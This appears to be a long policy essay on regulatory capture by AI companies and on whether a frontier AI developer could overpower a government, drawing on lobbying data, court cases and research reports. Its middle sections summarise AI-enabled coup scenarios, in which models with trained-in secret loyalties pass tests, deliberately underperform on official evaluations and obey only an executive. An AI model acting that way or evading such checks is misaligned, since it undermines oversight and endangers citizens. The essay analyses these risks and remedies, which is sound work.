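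The result made economists doubt regulation, but it rested on a mistake. The equation had the form

log(price) = a + b × R + …

where R should be 1 for a regulated state and 0 for any other. Stigler and Friedland entered 10 instead of 1, which made b ten times too small, and they used common logarithms instead of natural ones. Suppose regulation really cut prices by a quarter. The common logarithm of 0.75 is about −0.125, so b would come out as −0.0125, and a reader who took it for a natural logarithm would think prices had fallen by about 1%. When Peltzman corrected the errors and used the original data, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half. The estimate was still statistically weak, so it is poor evidence that regulation worked as well as poor evidence that it failed.

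Later findings have been less favorable to the regulators. Using data over time, Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995) found in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* that regulators responded more to the companies' concerns, stepping in when falling prices threatened profits.

Stigler's 1971 theory explained why regulatory capture might happen. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler treated regulation as a product. Governments can compel people to do things, and businesses try to buy the use of that power in four forms: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. In return, they offer campaign money, votes and jobs. They often prefer barriers to subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

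Producers tend to win because each has more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs each of 20 million households $5 a year and brings five companies $20 million each. No household would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $5, but each company would be willing to spend $1 million to keep it.

Stigler's theory predicts more capture than actually occurs. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that soon after he published it, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted many environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler's evidence also had explanations other than capture. States where railways carried freight over short distances had stricter weight limits for lorries, which Stigler attributed to railways trying to hold back a competitor. But short hauls are also common where people live close together, and heavy lorries are more dangerous there.

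### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately acted to cause this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

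Showing that a company gained from a rule therefore does not prove capture, since it might have gained by luck or from a rule that also served the public. Showing intent does not prove capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission, because it could become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested party expected.

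The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Engstrom (2013) notes that claims of capture depend on what policy would have been without it, which is difficult to establish. In an interview with ProMarket, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest by the laws Congress has passed, so that an agency is captured when industry pulls it away from the purpose of those laws. This test works well for agencies, but it cannot detect state capture, because in that case industry has already shaped the laws in its favor.

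Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. When capture is strong, the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system. Carpenter and Moss think weak capture is fairly common, and it calls for repairing the regulation rather than abolishing it.

### FirstEnergy

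A bribery case in Ohio comes close to meeting the whole standard. In 2017 FirstEnergy, an electricity company, failed to get the state legislature to rescue two unprofitable nuclear plants owned by its subsidiary. Over the next three years FirstEnergy and the subsidiary secretly gave about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, a state politician. Householder used the money to help elect allies, who made him speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. That July, Ohio enacted House Bill 6, which required electricity customers to pay about $1.3 billion, mostly to the two plants.

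One reasonable view of the public interest is that customers should get reliable, cheap electricity, and the law made electricity more expensive. Concern about carbon does not explain the law, although its supporters could argue that nuclear plants deserve help because they emit none. The same law subsidised two old coal plants and cut back the state's requirements for renewable energy and efficiency.

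The evidence of industry action is unusually good. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted its part and paid a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Some legislators may have voted for the bill to save jobs, but the failure in 2017 makes it hard to believe that the money had no effect.

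The payments to Householder were state capture, because they bought a law. FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company belonging to Sam Randazzo, shortly before he became chairman of the state commission that regulated FirstEnergy. That payment is closer to regulatory capture. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before his trial.

The money passed through a nonprofit that did not have to name its donors, so the public could not have traced it. Much of the case came from insiders. When opponents of the law tried to force a referendum, one of Householder's associates offered a worker on the referendum campaign $15,000 for information, and the worker went to the FBI. Agents arrested Householder a year after the law passed.

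### New York's RAISE Act

Few cases of suspected regulatory capture include a written admission. New York's RAISE Act, one of the first American laws on frontier models, is more typical in being hard to classify. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it heavily.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
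|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
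| Dedicated oversight office | None | A new one in the Department of Financial Services |

Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had objected in June that smaller companies might face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

If the public interest lies in preventing disasters, removing the ban made the law serve it less well. The smaller fines matter less, because Anthropic now takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and even a $30 million fine would hardly have hurt it. But the changes can also be reasonably defended on the grounds that developers should face similar rules in every state. Hochul's amendments copied much of a California law from that September, and the new office arguably made enforcement stronger.

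Causation is also unclear. Companies lobbied for changes, but Hochul had other reasons to make them. About eight days before she signed the bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a law resembling California's was less exposed to such a challenge. The best evidence would be the drafts. If phrases from an industry memo appeared in the governor's amendments but not in the California law, that would suggest the industry caused the change. As things stand, the case shows industry influence but does not prove capture. If it was capture, it was the weak kind, since New York still has a law.

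### Lobbying, elections and job moves

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, up 61% from a year earlier.

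Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The two main networks are Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's super PAC (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of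 the year.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The table shows that race and some of the closer contests in November.

| Race | Network and side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12 (primary) | Leading the Future, against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12 (primary) | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
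| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $0.6 million | Flint lost |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $0.3 million | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25 | Public First, for Scott Singer | $0.9 million | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $0.6 million | Evans lost |
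| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $0.3 million | Ricketts won |

These results do not suggest that either side can buy a seat. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future put most of its money for November into safe seats. Spending on safe seats may earn the winners' gratitude, and it improves a committee's record, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress. On Dahl's measure, a donation that raises a candidate's chance of winning from 97% to 98% gives the donor a power of only 0.01.

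Even Bores's defeat was an odd victory, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have had more effect on politicians elsewhere. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce a bill, and election results would not show that.

Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Nothing suggests bribery, but as in Ohio, outsiders would have trouble checking.

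People also move between the companies and the government. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, to advise on national security, two months after he left the Pentagon (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). An academic quoted in that article thought the job could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Sriram Krishnan, a candidate to run the planned Standards Authority, worked at Andreessen Horowitz before advising the White House on AI.

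Such moves could be explained by capture, but also by a shortage of people who understand both AI and government. An investigator would need to look at what the official did before leaving. If Driscoll's decisions on army contracts had begun to favour OpenAI once he was considering a job there, that would be evidence of capture in a way that his new job title is not.

### What experts thought in 2024

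*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most careful study of capture in AI policy, though it is already rather old. The study, which is linked to the research institute RAND, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own view is missing. With so few interviews, the study's counts show what these experts had noticed, not how common each practice was.

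In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials discuss, as an important way for companies to gain influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about the models in 9. Interviewees in only 4 thought donations and gifts were important at the time. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about rules that were too weak than about strict rules designed to shut out competitors.

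Donations have grown most since then. One interviewee singled out a 2023 promise by Andreessen Horowitz to fund sympathetic candidates, and the firm's founders have since given $50 million to a single network. Another thought developers were not yet trying to use regulation against competitors because they had not succeeded commercially. Anthropic's growth means that reason no longer applies. Several interviewees also feared that voluntary commitments would set the agenda for later regulation, and the September accord fits that description.

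Other conditions that favour capture have hardly changed. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on regulating technology, lists rapid innovation, officials who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* offers a newer catalogue of the industry's methods. It also draws lessons from efforts to prevent capture by tobacco, drug and oil companies, such as calls for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. Investigators can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but they would still have to show that a particular policy changed.

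### Rival companies and wasted money

There are two good reasons to doubt that AI companies are capturing the American government. One is that they often want opposite policies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which several large technology companies had lobbied for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When companies disagree, officials hear both sides, and each company has a reason to expose the other's deceptive tactics. The other reason is that AI has many opponents outside the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might also try to steer an AI regulator, and that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

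This is strong evidence against capture by the industry as a whole, but weaker evidence against capture by one company. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic supports regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, they would have to identify a rule that did little for safety and show that Congress or an agency adopted it because Anthropic pushed for it. Rivals can also share interests. None of them wants a heavy tax on AI companies, and two networks that both depend on AI money may never debate one.

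Heavy spending can also be a sign of weakness. A company with reliable allies in government does not need to spend millions on an election. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, and interpreted the spending on Graham as an industry's desperate attempt to keep its allies. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

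Lobbying spending is an unreliable sign of regulatory capture. Rising spending and repeated defeats suggest that a company is failing to persuade officials. There would be more reason to worry if a company spent less and less while officials kept deciding in its favour against the advice of their own experts. Anyone watching for capture should therefore follow the decisions and use spending figures only to choose which ones to examine.

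### When capture is enough, and when it prepares for more

A company that has captured its regulators may not need quasi-sovereign power. Suppose it wants to keep a rival out of the market. Acting alone, it would have to cut off the rival's chips or customers, and it might face an antitrust case. With a captured regulator, it could have the government refuse the rival a licence, and the courts and police would enforce the refusal. The company would fail the first test in the working definition because the state would still be performing the function, and anyone looking for private armies or company treaties would see nothing unusual.

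Capture can also make a power harder to take back. Officials who favour a company could cancel the second supplier's contract, leave technical posts unfilled, or close the government's own testing centre, and defend each decision as saving money. The second government in the pension example lost its independence through decisions like these, without any bribes. Once the alternatives are gone, the company no longer needs these officials, because their successors will depend on it too.

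Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in March 2021, about twenty months after enacting them. Repeal required only another law, because the state still had a working legislature and could stop paying without the company's permission. A law that closed the state's pension office would have been just as easy to repeal, but its effects would have been much harder to reverse.

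## The argument that a leading developer could overpower its government

Some researchers fear that a frontier developer that starts only a few months ahead of its rivals could one day stop a legislature from acting against it, which FirstEnergy could not do in Ohio, or even overthrow a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research institute Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. It covers how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) makes a shorter case about the leading AI company in particular.

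### Six premises

Put together, the two accounts rest on six premises:

1. AI greatly speeds up AI research.
2. A company with a short lead in time therefore gains a large capability lead.
3. It can keep its best system to itself.
4. It can convert that capability into military, economic or political power.
5. AI labour removes its need for cooperation from soldiers, officials and its own staff.
6. The government does not act in time.

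In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and replaces all its employees. It earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and military commanders.

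Someone can find each of the six premises likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 12%. Those figures are made up, and a 12% chance of losing control of the government would still be alarming. But if any one premise is weak, the risk is much lower.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

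Google has given two different accounts of how much AI is helping it build AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the process as a whole had not become much faster. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, gave more credit to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. He called it a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that he also credited it with the faster pace of releases.

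Both accounts could be true. AI might have improved the models without speeding up the whole research process much, or research might have sped up after Google collected its data. Google also had reasons to reassure readers in a safety report and to impress them in a newspaper interview.

By September, AI was making 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of requests to merge code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI made between 80% and 90% of their code changes.

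Even if AI wrote all the code, research would not speed up by the same amount. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster, because the other 20% now takes up nearly all the time. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

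Much of what remains slow is physical. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months and building a data centre takes years. It also expects progress to slow as researchers use up the easiest discoveries. Checking results is also difficult, because a computer can automatically verify a proof but not whether a new research direction is worth pursuing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* accepts that a fixed supply of computing power would limit how many experiments a company could run. But better algorithms have repeatedly let researchers get the same results with less computing, so the slow part of the work could speed up too. If better methods made that remaining 20% four times faster, the overall speed-up in the example would rise from 4.8 to about 17. This reply depends on algorithms continuing to improve as quickly without more chips,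 but past improvements came while the chip supply was growing fast.

Experts disagree about how far AI will automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a July 2025 workshop where some observers expected fully automated research and very rapid progress, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Later evidence has strengthened the case that AI is more than an ordinary software tool. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the research, according to ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026).

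Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly test scores, may not show how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking, among other measures, the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. This share should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. AI clearly does much of the work at the leading developers now, but none of this evidence comes close to showing a tenfold speed-up.

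### From three months to thirty

Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability for the last couple of years. At the ordinary pace of progress, customers barely notice such a gap. Now suppose the leader builds a system that makes its research ten times faster, and its nearest rival is three months from building something similar. While the rival catches up to that point, the leader makes

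10 × 3 = 30 months

of progress at the former pace. The rival then speeds up too. It is still only three months behind by the calendar, but its best system is as far behind the leader's as the best models of June 2024 were behind those of December 2026. With a twofold speed-up, the gap would be only six months.

For a sense of scale, AI models took only seven months to go from beating a small British test network to beating Zero Energy.

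One objection is that rivals would use their own AI to restrain the leader. This would work well if they stayed close, and in 2026 no company has kept the lead for long. In August the forecasting company FutureSearch found that Google's best models were roughly 15 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's widely used index and outside its top fifteen. TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described the company as trying to catch up, while SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of regaining the lead. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the index. Three weeks later, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were ahead again.

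These reversals are good evidence that no developer can count on a lasting lead at the current pace of research. They are weaker evidence against the second premise, because a company would need only a three-month lead when research accelerated. If the leader keeps changing, luck could decide which company is ahead at that point. Forethought adds that a leader could try to prolong its advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

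### Keeping the best system private

Developers already hold back some of their most capable systems. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Gemini 4 Carbon topped the index while it was available only to selected users. Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. It expects developers to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons research, from the public for good safety reasons.

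However, holding back a model costs money. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and customers might leave if a rival sold something better. This pressure is strongest when the leading companies have similarly capable models. A developer thirty months ahead could sell a model far weaker than its best one and still beat everything else on the market.

Spies or competitors might also steal the leader's model. But they would need enough chips to run it, and the faster the leader's research, the sooner a stolen copy would go out of date. Theft could also hand the power to a foreign government instead of spreading it more widely. Better security would make theft harder, but it would help the company keep a monopoly on its best system.

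### Turning capability into power

Companies have helped to overthrow governments before, usually in poor countries. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson gives the example of an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a "banana republic". He knows of no case of an arms manufacturer using its own weapons to stage a coup. The manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and soldiers are trained by the armed forces and strongly committed to the law. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to join the plot.

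Advanced AI could change both conditions. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and one developer's AI might design weapons for every manufacturer. A plotter would not need to control all of these weapons. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have won, and a small force can succeed if nobody visibly opposes it. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

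The 10% figure is a guess, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers on close to that scale. The company could instead try to build its own weapons in secret, but Forethought acknowledges that raising a significant military force today is slow and visible, and depends on many people. Its scenario avoids these obstacles by assuming robots that can do nearly all physical work, which no developer has.

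Leading developers are also far from rivaling the government in other kinds of power. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is about a fortieth of the US government's, and the AI industry's political spending had poor results in the midterm elections. Cyber capability has advanced furthest, but the ability to break into networks would not be enough to govern a country. The fourth premise therefore relies mainly on what much more capable systems might do.

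### Secret loyalties and staff who refuse

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could remove this check if a leader could replace those people with systems that obeyed only that leader. The systems might obey openly, for instance if a president insisted that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. They might also have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group.

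Forethought describes how a chief executive could spread a secret loyalty through successive generations of AI systems. The executive first replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation trains its successors to have the same loyalty. Eventually the armed forces buy some of these systems, which could pass every test and reveal their loyalty only when the executive gave an order. The army's inspectors might have little hope of finding the loyalty if the developer's technology was far ahead of theirs.

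Researchers have demonstrated parts of this on a small scale by building "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Training a secret loyalty into a prominent model would also have taken so much technical work that it would have been very hard to hide from colleagues.

Those colleagues are a serious obstacle to a corporate coup because they could refuse to help, warn the board or go to the police. The reply is that AI would eventually do their jobs, and that even before then executives could restrict access to the best systems, citing security. But people still guide most of the coding work at Google DeepMind, so a plot today would have to get past many of them. The fifth premise therefore requires much more automation than Google reports, and staff worried about a plot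 would need to act before they lost their jobs or their access.

### Whether the state would act in time

The US government acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but legislation takes longer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it. If AI research sped up tenfold, a developer could make as much progress in six months as it would previously have made in five years.

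Officials also have to know what the company has built. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, American companies had no duty to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on official tests so that the government underestimated it. Still, a government might take control of AI developers early if it feared them. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a company overpowering the state.

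### The gradual route

Power could also shift without a coup or a sudden leap in capability. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how elections could continue but matter less and less.

Part of the explanation is economic. People can withhold their labour, and governments need the taxes they pay on their wages. If AI did nearly all valuable work, a government could live off taxes on AI companies and depend less on its citizens. Political scientists see a similar problem, the resource curse, in some oil-rich autocracies, where rulers funded by oil have less reason to please the public. Wealth would also buy power more directly. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find, persuade and organise them, but could then pay for the computing power to run a million copies of an AI system instead.

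Hadshar also worries that people would understand less of what was happening. The world might change so fast that journalists and judges would need AI to decide what deserved their attention, and the companies that supplied it could bias the selection. In Hadshar's example, American political parties use the companies' AI to help choose candidates, who then compete to offer voters the best state handouts. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

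This route requires AI to replace most human work, which has not happened. Most of the US government's revenue still comes from taxes on people's pay and income, so the government has a strong reason to care whether they have jobs. The route does not require a single company to pull ahead, keep its best model secret or build weapons. Several companies could share the power, perhaps with officials.

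One objection is that nearly everyone, including many of today's elites and the weaker AI companies, would lose from such an arrangement, so they would unite to prevent it. Hadshar replies that events might move too fast, and that people might mistake a permanent loss of power for ordinary corruption. War or unemployment might distract them, and high investment returns might buy off those best able to resist.

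Each of these things could happen, but the reply about speed is much less persuasive if the change takes twenty years. Voters would have several elections in which to object, and legislators, while they still depended on workers' votes, could tax the companies. The danger of not noticing is harder to dismiss, because an attempted coup would be obvious once it began, but in a gradual change there might never be a particular day when people could say that they had lost control. Hadshar's worry also depends on further progress in AI. If systems had stayed as they were in December 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

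### Cotra's two remedies

Keeping several companies equally capable could stop any one of them from overpowering everyone else. Cotra doubts that anybody could arrange this precisely, and points out that a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. Huxiu reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new breakthrough model to build the next one. If every developer had to wait, the leader might stay three months ahead, but it could make much less progress in that time.

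Cotra's first remedy is to make companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. This would weaken the third premise directly and the second indirectly, because rivals could use the leader's system in their own research. In the earlier example, the leader's research has become ten times faster and its rival is three months behind, measured at the old pace of research. If buying the leader's system let the rival work four times as fast, it would make up those three months in about three weeks. By then the leader would be 7.5 months ahead by the same measure, instead of thirty.

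The drawback is that dangerous people could buy the same system. In April 2026, such a rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, including people who wanted to attack hospitals with it, or to stop using it internally. A developer could also set a price few could afford, and buyers with fewer chips could not run as many copies.

As a compromise, Forethought suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups instead of the whole public. People protecting critical systems would get cyber capabilities first. Auditors and the company's own staff would need its best research tools, so that nobody could use those tools to create a secret loyalty that the others couldn't detect. Someone would still have to decide whom to trust, and if the company decided, it would keep some of the power that the remedy is meant to remove.

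The second remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise. A law-abiding model would refuse to help with a coup, but it might have to decide what the law required when a president and a court disagreed.

Forethought considers several ways to handle such cases. If the model follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone might find an unanticipated loophole. Forethought mainly advises testing models in advance on an enormous number of unusual cases.

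Existing law also has gaps. Creating a secret loyalty might not be illegal in itself, so a model constrained only by the law could help create one. Developers could train models to refuse, but safety researchers sometimes build models with hidden goals to practise finding them, and a strict rule against helping would obstruct that work. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that it might be legal to make military robots follow the president's orders without further checks, because the framers of the US Constitution never considered a robot army. In that case, law-abiding models would do more to protect the government from the company than to protect citizens from the government.

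Both remedies need an outsider to check that companies comply. According to ifeng, Anthropic offered in September to give outside evaluators almost the same access its employees have, and OpenAI supported similar reviews. Such access could let evaluators see which models Anthropic uses internally and how it trains them, but the offer is voluntary.

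## What governments can still do to AI companies

In 2026, before any developer had built a large capability lead, the US government barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. In a separate dispute, it issued an order that cut off every customer's access to two of the company's models. These cases are the best evidence so far on revocability, because outsiders could see how long each action took and some of the losses it caused.

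### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified settings until early 2026. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

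These limits were purely contractual. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military could not negotiate every use with a supplier, or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Officials were also alarmed that an Anthropic executive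 had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can make companies give priority to government orders.

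Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, and made the formal designation on 3 March.

### Two laws and two courts

The government had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. A California court temporarily blocked the wider ban, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could then work with other agencies but not the Pentagon. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

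On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no evidence that it would sabotage its models. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract after the designation and were still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

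On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

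The rulings also differ on how much control the company had. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no back door into a model once the Pentagon was running it. The appeals judges replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because a government that runs its own copy still depends on the developer for the next version, which is only months away.

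*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the government's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

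On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

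### Seven months to replace a model

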